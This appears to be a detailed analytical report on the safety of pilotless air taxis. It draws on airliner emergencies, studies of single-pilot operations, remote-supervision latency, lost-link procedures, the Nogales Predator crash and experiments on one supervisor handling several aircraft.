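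Controlling height was harder. An aircraft with its control surfaces stuck tends to return to one particular speed. If it flies too slowly, it loses lift, descends and picks up speed. It then has too much lift, so it climbs and slows down. Each swing took about a minute, and the pilots could damp the swings only with small, well-timed changes in thrust. These changes took 20 to 40 seconds to have their full effect, so any correction in the last half-minute before landing came too late.

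After 44 minutes the aircraft reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. It touched down at about 215 knots while descending at 1,620 feet a minute, and the right wingtip hit first. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died, one of them a month later.

The NTSB then asked other DC-10 pilots to try the landing in a simulator. They could control the speed, the direction or the touchdown point separately, but rarely all three together. The investigators concluded that training would not help and that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway. They also found that the airline's maintenance experts, whom the crew consulted from the air, had offered no useful guidance. The crew improvised a way to reach an airport with rescue services, and 184 people survived.

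### Qantas 32

The crew of Qantas 32 had more help and much more time. On 4 November 2010 a turbine disc burst in one engine of an Airbus A380 about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments punctured the left wing and cut bundles of wiring. The cockpit's alert system, which lists faults and the steps to take for each, began to show one message after another.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) describes how the crew responded to the failure. The captain kept control of the aircraft and told the first officer to start the listed procedures. The pilots considered returning at once, but the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they chose to circle near the airport while they worked through the messages. They reviewed that decision several times. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes.

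Five pilots were in the cockpit because two check captains were on board for training. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage. A Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out the tail camera picture on the seatback screens, which showed fuel streaming from the left wing.

The crew decided not to follow the alert system's instructions to transfer more fuel, because they no longer trusted the fuel system. Software that only carried out the listed procedures would have transferred the fuel. To avoid this, it would have needed to detect that the damage went beyond what the procedures were written for.

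Before landing, the pilots tested how the aircraft handled each time they changed its configuration, for instance by extending the flaps. They had trouble calculating the landing distance because so many systems had failed. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody on board was hurt.

Qantas 32 is a weaker example of improvisation than United 232. The ATSB credited the crew with competent teamwork and with following standard procedures. The crew decided which procedures still made sense, and they had time to do this because the A380 remained flyable for well over an hour.

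### Crews that cause accidents

A pilot can also destroy an aircraft that has nothing wrong with it. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An aircraft without a cockpit removes this danger, although someone with access to the ground station or the software could still do harm.

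Pilots make ordinary mistakes much more often than they commit murder. In its report on US Airways 1549, the NTSB noted that pilots under stress can focus on one problem and forget routine tasks. It cited a 1996 accident in Houston in which a Continental Airlines crew landed with the wheels up. Stress does not affect software, and a working program can check the landing gear on every approach.

But accident records are a poor guide to what would happen without pilots, because the accidents that pilots prevent are much harder to count than those that happen. A crash leads to an investigation and a report, while a pilot who notices a false reading, ignores it and lands normally may leave only a line in a maintenance log.

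Whether removing crews would make flying safer depends on how often they save flights that software could not, which is unknown. Suppose, hypothetically, that crew errors cause eight fatal accidents in every 10 million flights. Removing crews would prevent those eight accidents, but it would also lose any flights that a crew would have saved and software could not. If there were more than eight such flights in every 10 million, or one in every 1.25 million, flying would become more dangerous. New mistakes by engineers and ground staff would lower that threshold.

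Observers who ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights can record how often crews deal with malfunctions. Those records alone would not show how often a pilot is needed, because software could handle many malfunctions too. A useful study would replay each malfunction in a simulator without the pilot's response and count how often the automated aircraft got into danger.

### Qantas 72

Sometimes the automation causes the emergency. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. About two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down so abruptly that almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

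The three units were supposed to prevent this. The computers normally averaged the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) from the first two units. If one of those readings suddenly jumped away from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. But they could accept a second false spike if it came exactly 1.2 seconds after the first. They then acted as though the wing were close to stalling and pushed the nose down.

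The captain pulled back on his control stick. The aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, and then he recovered the lost height. He had already stopped relying on his own display, because its speed and height readings were jumping about while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first. The crew could not rule out a third, so they diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

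The crew contained the emergency, but the aircraft might not have crashed without them. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that this design flaw could have led to anything worse, since each faulty command was brief. Crews also cannot always contain such a fault. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false angle-of-attack reading, and the pilots could not regain control.

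The A330's designers carried out reviews, safety analysis, tests and simulations in the early 1990s, but none of these found the flaw. It affected an aircraft's flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, which was within the limit regulators set for a failure of this severity. The air data units failed in the same way on two other flights, but neither aircraft dived. An air taxi maker with far less flying experience should expect some of its own flaws to remain hidden too.

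### Europe's study of smaller crews

If two pilots protect against surprises, one might protect less. Aircraft manufacturers asked EASA to consider letting airliners fly with one pilot at the controls, either during the cruise while the other pilot slept or for the whole flight with only one pilot aboard. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots.

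*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the work on the first proposal. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed people in the industry, ran a large survey and carried out two simulator experiments. In an A320 simulator, they studied fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep. In an A350 simulator, they gave pilots normal and abnormal situations while one was flying alone. They then compared one-pilot and two-pilot flights, task by task.

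When a problem cut the rest period short, the crews had difficulty working as a team again. The sleeping pilot had to wake up and catch up on events, and the other had to explain the problem while dealing with it. The experiment did not find that grogginess worsened the crews' performance, but earlier research suggested that grogginess could last up to 35 minutes. Pilots also found it unrealistic to sit out a fixed recovery period during an emergency, especially if the captain had been asleep.

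In 2025 the study concluded that there was not enough evidence that one pilot in a current cockpit would be as safe as two. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the researchers took today's cockpit as their reference. Manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. The conclusion therefore does not show that every possible one-pilot design would be less safe.

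IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs depend on the answer, but that does not make the argument wrong. EASA has left room for new technology, but before it reconsiders single-pilot operations, it wants cockpits that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide automatic backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

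Much of the study does not apply to an aircraft with no pilot on board to fall asleep or become ill. EASA's two-pilot rule covers jets and aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, so a regulator should compare a pilotless two- or four-seat air taxi with the same aircraft flown by one pilot rather than two.

EASA expects anyone who wants to remove a pilot to demonstrate equivalent safety. Airliner manufacturers, despite decades of experience, have not yet done so for removing the second pilot during cruise. The same burden of proof applies to air taxi makers, who want to remove the only pilot from take-off to landing.

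### Planners for damaged aircraft

One clear advantage of software in an emergency like US Airways 1549 is speed. In 2010 researchers tested an automatic planner on the same double engine failure. It worked out landing plans in less than a second on an ordinary computer and found that LaGuardia's runways were within reach if the turn began within about 16 seconds of the bird strike. With more delay, only a runway with a less favourable wind was within reach, and eventually the only option was to land on water.

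The real captain took control of the aircraft about 12 seconds after the bird strike, and about a minute after the strike he told controllers he might end up in the river. A computer that detected the loss of thrust at once could have begun the turn in time.

But the researchers had told their planner that the engines were producing no thrust. On the real flight, both engines kept turning and burning fuel. Their sensors could show that something was wrong, but not what kind of damage had occurred or whether the thrust would come back. The NTSB found that no commercially available engine could make that diagnosis, and that American projects to develop the technology had ended for lack of money. Without it, a planner might treat the loss of thrust as permanent and abandon a flight that could have continued, or delay until the aircraft could no longer reach a runway.

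Automated planners are also limited to the landing places their designers listed, which for Garmin Autoland are airports. Designers can add rivers, an obvious option since an airliner ditched in the Hudson in 2009, but they have to think of this beforehand and decide when a river is better than a runway the aircraft might narrowly fail to reach.

Software can also fly some damaged aircraft better than people can, if engineers have prepared it for that kind of damage. After the Sioux City accident, NASA developed software that steered by engine thrust alone, making the small, frequent corrections that the United crew had struggled to time. In 1995 it landed an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, while a pilot chose the direction and rate of descent. But the test aircraft was undamaged, and NASA wrote the software years after the United crew had discovered the need for it.

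### From airliners to air taxis

The airliner crews relied on things that a small air taxi does not have. The low-flying, wingless EH216-S differs most.

| Emergency | Time from failure to landing | What the crew relied on | The same need in an EH216-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Airways 1549 | 3.5 minutes | Height to glide and a river within reach | It cannot glide, and may have only seconds |
| United 232 | 44 minutes | Steering with the remaining engines | Software always steers by changing propeller thrust |
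| Qantas 32 | 1 hour 46 minutes | Fuel, five pilots and a look at the damage | Little battery reserve and nobody to inspect the aircraft |
| Qantas 72 | 50 minutes | A captain who could compare displays and take over | Nobody on board can take over |

Air taxis have little energy in reserve, which limits what any pilot could do in an emergency. At EHang's advertised range of 30 kilometres and the permitted top speed of 90 kilometres an hour, a full battery lasts about 20 minutes. The crew of Qantas 32 spent more than twice that long on their initial procedures. An air taxi pilot would have to land before finding out what had happened.

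A pilot would also be little use if all the flight computers on an EH216-S failed. A person cannot balance an aircraft by adjusting 16 propellers, so even a piloted version would need software to stay upright. If one motor fails, the computers can change the thrust of the others much faster than the United crew could change the thrust of a jet engine, so a pilot would probably help little with sudden failures of this kind.

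The aircraft could gain more from a pilot in slower emergencies, when it can still fly but something has gone wrong that the software's rules don't cover, such as smoke in the cabin, a new crane beside the landing pad, or a vibration that no sensor picks up. A pilot could notice any of these and choose another place to land with a few minutes of battery left. Wisk's Generation 6 has a wing, which might give a pilot more time to do this.

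Having few systems is an advantage because engineers can examine more of the ways failures might combine. An EH216-S has no fuel tanks to leak and far fewer connected systems than an A380. But its motors share batteries, wiring and software, so several could still fail together.

Flight experience is a weaker protection for now. Even if each of EHang's nearly 100,000 reported flights had lasted 20 minutes, they would total about 33,000 hours. The A330's flaw appeared once in more than 800 times as much flying. Regulators could partly make up for this by asking engineers from outside the company to invent failures, then comparing how the automatic system and an air taxi pilot handle them in a simulator. The piloted eVTOLs that Wisk's competitors are developing would suit this comparison.

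## How quickly can a person on the ground step in?

A person on the ground can supply some of the judgement that rule-based software lacks, if there is time. That person has to learn of the problem, understand it, and get an order to the aircraft while the order is still useful. There is probably enough time to respond to a new crane beside the landing pad, but probably not to a sudden motor failure at 100 metres.

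### Where the seconds go

Delay builds up in stages. A sensor registers a change, and onboard software checks whether it is a real fault. The software then encodes and transmits the data, which the ground station decodes and displays. The remote supervisor has to notice the alert, work out what it means, choose a response and enter a command. The command then travels back to the aircraft, which takes a moment to turn or slow down.

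Transmission usually accounts for a small part of the time a person on the ground needs to step in. On a direct radio link, a signal reaches a ground station 50 kilometres away in less than a fifth of a millisecond, and the equipment typically adds tens of milliseconds. A round trip over a 4G mobile network typically takes 30 to 100 milliseconds in good coverage, but can take much longer when the network is busy. Links through satellites a few hundred kilometres up can be similarly fast. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and back down. A command and its reply therefore take about half a second, plus the equipment delay.

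According to New Atlas, Wisk's Generation 6 cruises at 120 knots, or about 62 metres a second. It travels about 31 metres during a signal's half-second round trip to a geostationary satellite, and about 620 metres if a person takes ten seconds to respond. The table uses assumed times for a fault reported over a good mobile link.

| Stage | Assumed time | Distance covered at 62 m/s |
|---|---|---|
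| Sensors and software detect the fault | 0.2 s | 12 m |
| The data is encoded, sent and displayed | 0.3 s | 19 m |
| The supervisor notices the alert | 2 s | 124 m |
| The supervisor works out what it means | 5 s | 310 m |
| The supervisor decides and enters a command | 3 s | 186 m |
| The command returns | 0.1 s | 6 m |
| The aircraft begins to respond | 0.5 s | 31 m |
| Total | 11.1 s | 688 m |

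Switching to a geostationary satellite would add a delay of roughly 0.4 seconds, in which the aircraft would travel about 25 metres. A faster link therefore saves little time unless the person also responds faster.

Ten seconds is a fairly quick response. The captain of US Airways 1549 was sitting in the cockpit and still needed about 12 seconds just to take control. Investigators allowed 35 seconds for a realistic decision in one simulator run, and a Generation 6 would travel about 2.2 kilometres in that time.

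### Standards for the control link

Aviation standards use four quantities to specify how well a control link must perform. *Transaction time* is the longest that an exchange, such as a command and its acknowledgement, may take. *Continuity* is the chance that an exchange, once started, finishes within that time. *Availability* is the chance that the link is working when someone needs it, and *integrity* concerns undetected errors. If the maximum transaction time is three seconds and the required continuity is 99.9%, one exchange in 1,000 may finish late or not at all, and the designers must decide what the aircraft does when that happens.

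The maximum acceptable delay on the link between the ground and the aircraft depends on the task. It is much shorter for steering by hand than for sending a new destination.

The Chinese conditions for certifying the EH216-S set no maximum time for a person on the ground to step in. The text China presented in ICAO's *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022) requires only that latency not have "any adverse effect" on the transmission of commands and monitoring data. It also requires redundant links and, if they use commercial mobile networks, more than one network provider. The provider requirement matters because EHang's *Passenger Transportation* describes a 4G and 5G connection between the aircraft and the command centre.

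Neither the latency rule nor the redundancy rule covers video, so a supervisor could still have a working command link after the video from the aircraft has frozen.

### Why nobody can balance an aircraft over a slow link

Suppose a gust sets an aircraft rocking from side to side, one full cycle each second, and a remote pilot tries to steady it over a link with a half-second delay. The pilot sees the aircraft lean left and steers right. By the time the command arrives, the aircraft is leaning right, and the correction pushes it farther over.

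What matters is the delay as a share of the swing. Engineers express it as an angle, with a full swing counting as 360 degrees:

lag = 360° × delay ÷ time for one swing

If an aircraft swings back and forth once a second, a half-second delay makes the pilot's corrections lag by 180 degrees, so every correction pushes the wrong way. A delay of 0.1 seconds causes a lag of 36 degrees, which a pilot may be able to handle. United 232's climbs and descents took about a minute each, so a half-second delay would have caused a lag of only 3 degrees.

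A US military specification for piloted aircraft, MIL-F-8785C, allowed no more than 0.1 seconds between a pilot's input and the aircraft's response for the best handling grade, and 0.25 seconds for the lowest acceptable one. A geostationary satellite link adds a delay of 0.5 seconds, twice the longer limit, on top of the pilot's reaction time. For years, US Air Force crews who flew Predator drones by satellite from the United States left take-offs and landings to crews near the runway, who had a direct radio link.

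Experiments on delayed control support this. Neumeier and colleagues (2019) had 28 people drive a simulated car remotely and found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds already made their driving worse. In early experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sheridan and Ferrell found that people working a remote manipulator with delays of up to about three seconds learned to make a small movement, then stop and wait to see the result. An aircraft that relies on its wings for lift cannot stop in the air, and one that hovers uses up its battery while it waits.

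Latency therefore rules out stabilising an air taxi by hand over a slow link, and it makes manual landing a poor backup. A supervisor can still make decisions that stay valid for tens of seconds, such as choosing a diversion. If a landing pad is blocked while a Generation 6 is three kilometres away, the aircraft takes 48 seconds to reach it at cruise speed, so a supervisor who needs ten seconds to send it elsewhere has plenty of time.

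Even these commands must allow for delay. A supervisor who orders an immediate landing sees where the aircraft was some seconds earlier, and it may be over different ground by the time the order arrives. The software should therefore choose the exact landing spot from the aircraft's position when it receives the order.

### Taking over from software

Driverless-car research offers the most measurements of how long people take to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no urgency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading, and the slowest driver took nearly 26 seconds. Zhang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies and found a shorter average, about 2.7 seconds.

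These times measure when drivers took the controls or began to respond, which they can do before they understand the situation. The drivers could also see the road directly. A remote supervisor has to work out what is happening from a screen, and will probably take longer. An operator planning for emergencies should care more about the slowest responses than about the average.

Surprise makes even experienced pilots less reliable. Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 airline pilots abnormal events in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well when events came as they had practised them, but when events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot.

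Handing an aircraft from one person to another takes further time. *Toward single pilot operations*, by Martins, Lieb and colleagues, sets out a procedure for an airliner whose only pilot has collapsed during the cruise. The autopilot holds the last cleared route while a ground pilot calls the cockpit to rule out a false alarm. The ground pilot then takes control, warns air traffic controllers and briefs a stand-by colleague. That colleague takes over after understanding the situation well enough, then chooses an airport from a list that software provides.

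This could work for an airliner with hours of fuel, but an air taxi with a few minutes of battery left could not wait for two changes of command. Martins and colleagues also warn that handovers between ground stations are among the most critical phases of remote flight, because differences between the stations' setups can cause abrupt manoeuvres or loss of control.

Wisk has tested its supervisor display on pilots and non-pilots. Its *Creating a New Role in Aviation* describes a round of tests in which controllers' instructions forced changes to the flight plan. The company reports that some changes to the display and procedures improved performance significantly, but it gives no response times or error rates. Regulators would need those figures to judge whether they can rely on a supervisor for any urgent task.

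### Which commands does the supervisor have?

Reports differ on whether Wisk's supervisor can fly the aircraft manually. Wisk's own account is that the supervisor cannot. There is no "stick and rudder pedals" in the system, and the supervisor sends commands that the aircraft carries out by itself. Wisk gives three examples:

- go to another landing site if the planned one is unavailable
- change course in response to air traffic control
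- make an immediate precautionary landing

Lovegren, Wisk's autonomy chief, told Aviation Week the same thing and said it applies even in an emergency. He did not want supervisors to go from a relaxed state to "suddenly being a fighter pilot". Some of the confusion may come from Wisk's looser wording when it unveiled the Generation 6. It said only that supervisors could "intervene when needed", which a reader could easily take to include manual flight.

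EHang's documents are less precise. In its annual report for 2025, EHang lists "remote control in emergencies to take contingency measures" among the functions of its command system, without naming the measures. EHang's web page *The world’s first commercially operational pilotless human-carrying eVTOL aircraft* says that an onboard system decides whether to continue or land, and that the command centre can intervene.

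The Chinese certification conditions go further than EHang's marketing, with a clause headed "Manual Flight" that covers the remote crew's direct control of the aircraft. The crew's inputs must stay within the flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres that the aircraft can safely perform. ICAO's copy of the conditions also says that the flight control system must not depend on the data links. This probably means that a crew member can tell the aircraft to climb, turn or descend, while onboard computers balance it by adjusting the propellers. *Special conditions for eVTOL* (2024), from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), similarly defines "remote control" as carrying out operations such as climbing, hovering, level flight and descent from a ground station.

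An EH216-S crew appears to have more control than a Wisk supervisor, though it is unclear how much of that control EHang lets its crews use in practice. The extra control could help if, for example, the software chose an unsuitable field and a crew member could see a clear patch beside it. It also lets a person interfere with a landing that the software was handling well.

EHang doesn't make clear whose decision takes priority if the ground crew and the aircraft's onboard system choose differently. Its passenger-transport page says the command and control system will automatically select another route in an emergency, while its product page says the onboard system decides whether to continue or land. The certification conditions require a clear order of priority among ground stations, but that order would not resolve conflicting decisions by the crew and the onboard system. For airliners,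 Martins and colleagues propose that onboard software should reject any instruction that exceeds the aircraft's performance limits.

### When the link fails

Radio links often drop out briefly, so the lost-link procedure begins only after a timer runs out. The timer starts when valid messages stop arriving and resets if they resume. A longer timer causes fewer needless diversions but leaves the aircraft flying for longer without oversight. With a ten-second timer, a Generation 6 at cruise speed would travel 620 metres before the procedure began.

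The procedure may have the aircraft continue, return, wait for the link to recover or land at a particular site. Each choice is right in some circumstances. Continuing makes sense if the destination is clear, but not if another aircraft has broken down on the pad and the link failed before the supervisor could report it. Waiting suits a drone with hours of fuel better than an air taxi with little battery left.

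The Chinese conditions require the EH216-S to reconnect automatically and to fly independently until it does. The manufacturer's flight manual must describe the crew's procedures for each operational situation.

Controllers cannot directly see that a data link has broken. If the aircraft has a transponder, they see its position, its height and perhaps a special code, which in the United States is 7400 for an unmanned aircraft that has lost its link. They can then clear the airspace ahead if they know which procedure the aircraft will follow. The EH216-S currently flies outside controlled airspace, so its operator, rather than a controller, has to pass on the warning.

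An emergency can also cause the link to fail. An electrical fault may disable the radio along with a motor, or a descending aircraft may drop behind buildings that block the signal. A storm may damage both the aircraft and the mobile network. A link that works 99.9% of the time on ordinary flights may therefore be much less reliable in the minutes when a supervisor needs it.

### The Nogales crash

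On 25 April 2006 an unmanned aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its crew on the ground had a failed handover between two consoles. US Customs and Border Protection used the aircraft, a Predator B with a 20-metre wingspan, to patrol the Mexican border. It crashed within 100 yards (91 metres) of a house, but nobody was hurt.

The ground station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. One lever worked the engine's fuel valve on the console in control of the aircraft and adjusted the opening of the camera lens on the other. The camera operator usually left it in the middle, which locked the lens setting. If control of the aircraft switched to that console, the same lever position shut off the fuel.

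The pilot's console froze that night. A log listed 16 such freezes since the previous December. Under the checklist, he should have matched the levers before switching consoles, but he was in a hurry and did not use it. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) records that he had 27 hours on the type and had not completed the training on handovers. The instructor who should have been with him was in another building.

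Recorded data shows what happened next:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console |
| 3:32:58 | The lever is in the fuel cut-off position |
| 3:33:01 | An engine warning appears on a lower screen |
| 3:33:15 | The camera picture is lost |
| 3:35:03 | All data from the aircraft is lost |

The warning appeared within four seconds, and data kept arriving for another two minutes. But the camera console's main display did not show engine readings, and the audible alarm used one tone for every fault. A technician heard it and assumed the satellite link had failed. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and he mistakenly thought the second console had frozen too. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly.

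Instead, the crew switched off the ground transmitter to start the lost-link procedure, which should have made the aircraft climb and follow a preset course. Without an engine it could not climb, so it followed the course while losing height until it was too low for the ground station's radio to reach. It had already shut down its satellite link and transponder to save its battery, and the automatic engine restart could not work without the satellite system.

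Controllers expected the aircraft to fly at 15,000 feet, as it had on earlier occasions when the link failed. After they lost its transponder signal, they blocked the airspace from that height to the ground. They asked the pilot where the aircraft was, but he didn't know. Neither he nor the controllers declared an emergency. The aircraft hit the ground at about 3:50, some 17 minutes after the handover, and searchers found it more than two and a half hours later.

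The lost-link plan also had faults. Its initial altitude was 9,000 feet, well below the 14,000 to 16,000 feet reserved for the aircraft, so the aircraft could have left its protected airspace even with a working engine. The plan also included no way to land. If the link never returned, the aircraft would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. The contractor had chosen the route using satellite pictures on a website, some up to three years old.

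The NTSB asked for warnings ranked by urgency, a transponder that keeps working after an engine failure, and a route to a safe crash site if the control link is lost. An air taxi carrying passengers has no safe place to crash, so it must be able to land without the link, and its radios need power that a propulsion failure cannot cut off.

Nogales is an old accident involving a badly designed console, so its crew's performance is a poor guide to how crews typically perform. The Chinese conditions already require clear warnings and handovers that do not endanger the flight. But a faster link would not have saved the Predator, because the crew had the information they needed within seconds and did not recognise it.

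### What the person on the ground misses

A remote supervisor misses the vibrations, sounds and smells that can alert a pilot on board. The Chinese conditions partly make up for this by requiring camera images from inside and outside the cabin, and a voice link that both passengers and the crew can open. A passenger can then report a smell, but the supervisor has to judge how serious it is from a frightened, untrained person's description.

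Robert Joslin, an aviation researcher at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, suggests reproducing more of these cues on the ground. In *Remote control*, an article in the Royal Aeronautical Society's magazine, he proposes ground stations that imitate vibration, engine noise, glare and even the smell of smoke.

These additions could help a supervisor notice a problem, but they depend on what the aircraft's sensors pick up. A ground station can release a smoky smell only after a sensor on board has detected smoke, and the onboard software would get that signal first. Live sound from a microphone seems more promising, because an experienced person might recognise a failing bearing that the software has no rule for.

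### Does it matter who would die in the crash?

Joslin argues that someone on the ground may accept more risk than a pilot on board, who is in the same danger as the passengers. Joslin calls this shared danger *shared fate*.

One of his two kinds of evidence is a set of transcripts from US military drone accidents, in which he finds a detached attitude to the aircraft's safety. In one, a crew member remarks, "Yeah, we crashed." But those drones had no passengers, so a casual tone about losing one is weak evidence of how the same crew would act with passengers aboard. Accident transcripts also leave out the crews who were careful and landed safely.

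The other evidence comes from studies, which Joslin does not name, of ground stations that let remote pilots feel the aircraft's motion. The pilots manoeuvred less aggressively, which is relevant to the design of ground stations, but feeling the motion did not increase their own risk of dying. They may have flown more gently because the motion was uncomfortable, or because it gave them more information about what the aircraft was doing.

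Sharing the passengers' danger does not always make a pilot safer. It did not stop the Germanwings co-pilot from deliberately crashing his plane, and the investigators of US Airways 1549 thought stress contributed to the captain flying too slowly. Air traffic controllers make decisions about other people's safety every day without being on board.

The effect could also be the opposite. A supervisor who orders a precautionary landing risks annoying a passenger and stranding an aircraft, while one who lets a damaged aircraft continue may be blamed for deaths. Pressure from the operator to keep flights on time would discourage precautionary landings.

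An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give pilots the same simulated faults with and without motion, tell some that the aircraft was empty and others that it was carrying passengers, and compare how soon they chose to land. The pilots' own lives would still not be at risk, but the experiment would show whether the detachment in the military transcripts persists when pilots are told there are people in the cabin.

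In Wisk's design, software flies the aircraft, so the supervisor has few chances to take risks during the flight. The supervisor's more important decision may come before departure. Lovegren told Aviation Week that supervisors might track the weather and approve take-offs. A supervisor deciding whether to send an aircraft out in worsening wind would have time to weigh the danger, which only the passengers would face.

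## Can one person supervise several aircraft when something goes wrong?

A remote supervisor who needs ten seconds to respond to one aircraft will need longer if a second aircraft already has a problem. Wisk plans for each supervisor to oversee three aircraft at once. Experiments suggest that one person can manage three aircraft when only one needs attention. There is much less evidence about what happens when all three have problems at once, as they might in a storm or a power cut.

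### Why operators want it

If each supervisor watches only one aircraft, moving the pilot to the ground frees a seat on board, but the operator still pays one person for every aircraft in the air. With three aircraft per supervisor, it pays a third as much for supervision. Erick Corona, Wisk's head of system and operations integration, said in a company announcement (Wisk, 2026) that proving one person can safely supervise several aircraft is "paramount to making commercial air taxi operations scalable and affordable". According to AVweb, NASA has also studied the idea for cargo aircraft because of rising demand, operating costs and a limited supply of pilots.

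In normal flight, a Wisk supervisor will start each trip, monitor it and talk to air traffic control. The aircraft is supposed to keep clear of other traffic and respond to its own faults. The supervisor will also work with fleet managers, hospitality managers and ground crew to keep flights safe and on time.

Talking to controllers could take up much of the supervisor's attention. In one NASA simulation, an air taxi flight from San Jose to the San Francisco ferry terminal required seven radio calls to four control towers. One person cannot hold two of these conversations at once. UST Media reports that drone operators in the United States already run several aircraft per pilot, but mainly around Dallas, in special airspace where they rarely need to speak to controllers.

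### The Wisk and NASA simulation

In July 2026 Wisk announced that it had tested its ratio of one supervisor to three aircraft in simulations with NASA. Engineers connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to a full-scale control tower simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The simulated aircraft flew set instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometres apart. Wisk's staff supervised the aircraft, while NASA's controllers used their existing tools and procedures to handle them alongside ordinary traffic.

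The tests lasted four days, according to Brinkmann, who covers air taxis for the magazine Aerospace America. Wisk and NASA wrote the scenarios together, including emergencies. Annie Cheng, who manages Wisk's operations programme, told Brinkmann that an aircraft might miss its approach and land somewhere else, and that one supervisor might face more than one emergency at once.

The teams measured how quickly supervisors replied on the radio, how long tasks were delayed and how well supervisors understood the situation. They also measured workload with two standard questionnaires, NASA's Task Load Index and the Bedford scale, on which people rate their own effort or spare capacity.

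Wisk called the simulation a success and said it supported the feasibility of the ratio. But it released no response times, workload scores or error counts, and it declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated. NASA does not appear to have published the results either. According to its page, NASA's *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles Subproject*, which covered remote supervision, has ended, and NASA stopped updating the page in February 2026. For now, the only public evidence of success is Wisk's own account, and Wisk's business depends on that success. Wisk could strengthen its case by publishing the supervisors' response times with one, two and three aircraft, and separately for the runs with two emergencies.

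Wisk also said this was the first such study in controlled airspace. That can be true only in a narrow sense, because in September 2022 NASA had pilots manage four or twelve simulated air taxis through the controlled airspace around San Jose and San Francisco.

Wisk has not said when it will try the ratio with real aircraft, according to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026). Other companies' flights provide limited evidence about the ratio. *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight* (Case, September 2026) describes how Joby's converted Cessna Caravan crossed the United States in stages while a pilot on the ground supervised from as far as 3,738 kilometres away. A safety pilot on board never touched the controls. The trip showed that supervision can work over long distances, but it involved only one aircraft.

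### What other experiments found

In an earlier experiment published by NASA, 15 military drone pilots each controlled one, three and five simulated Reaper drones in busy Californian airspace (Monk, Rorie and colleagues, *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*). In each 40-minute run, six other aircraft would come too close unless the pilot acted. The pilots also had to send their drones to circle over a series of targets for a set time.

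| Result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which safe separation was lost | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Average response to a single conflict, for the aircraft on the main display | 12.7 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Average response for the other aircraft when two had conflicts at once | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Average extra time left circling after a task was complete | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |

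The three losses of separation are too few to show a trend. None occurred with one aircraft, but that result is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 3.4%. Only one loss came from a slow response. In the other two, the pilot avoided the conflict but then returned to the route too soon.

Pilots responded to a single conflict about as quickly with five aircraft as with one. When two aircraft had conflicts at the same moment, pilots usually dealt with the one on the main display first, and the other waited about 30 seconds. The system marks a course in yellow if it would lead to a loss of separation in 25 to 55 seconds, so a 30-second delay uses up more than half of even the longest warning. Some pilots didn't notice the second conflict until it became urgent and set off another alarm.

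Pilots neglected things that had no alarm. When a drone finished its task, it kept circling, and pilots with five drones left it circling for more than three and a half minutes on average. An air taxi supervisor might similarly overlook a passenger who looks unwell or a battery that is draining slightly too fast.

The pilots told the researchers that three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage. They had to enter every route and manoeuvre themselves, while Wisk's aircraft are supposed to do most of that work, so a Wisk supervisor might manage more. But the drones carried no passengers and had plenty of fuel, which may have made them easier to manage.

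More recent research by NASA's Langley centre and the Florida Institute of Technology suggests a similar limit. Operators who saw mock-ups of a ten-aircraft display said that watching so many would leave them much less attention for the rest of the ground station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task", according to a January 2026 report in Aerospace America. They also found that operators could focus on only one problem at a time. These findings come from operators' comments rather than counts of their mistakes. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, warned that a safe number for one kind of aircraft may not suit another, because it depends on what the operator has to do.

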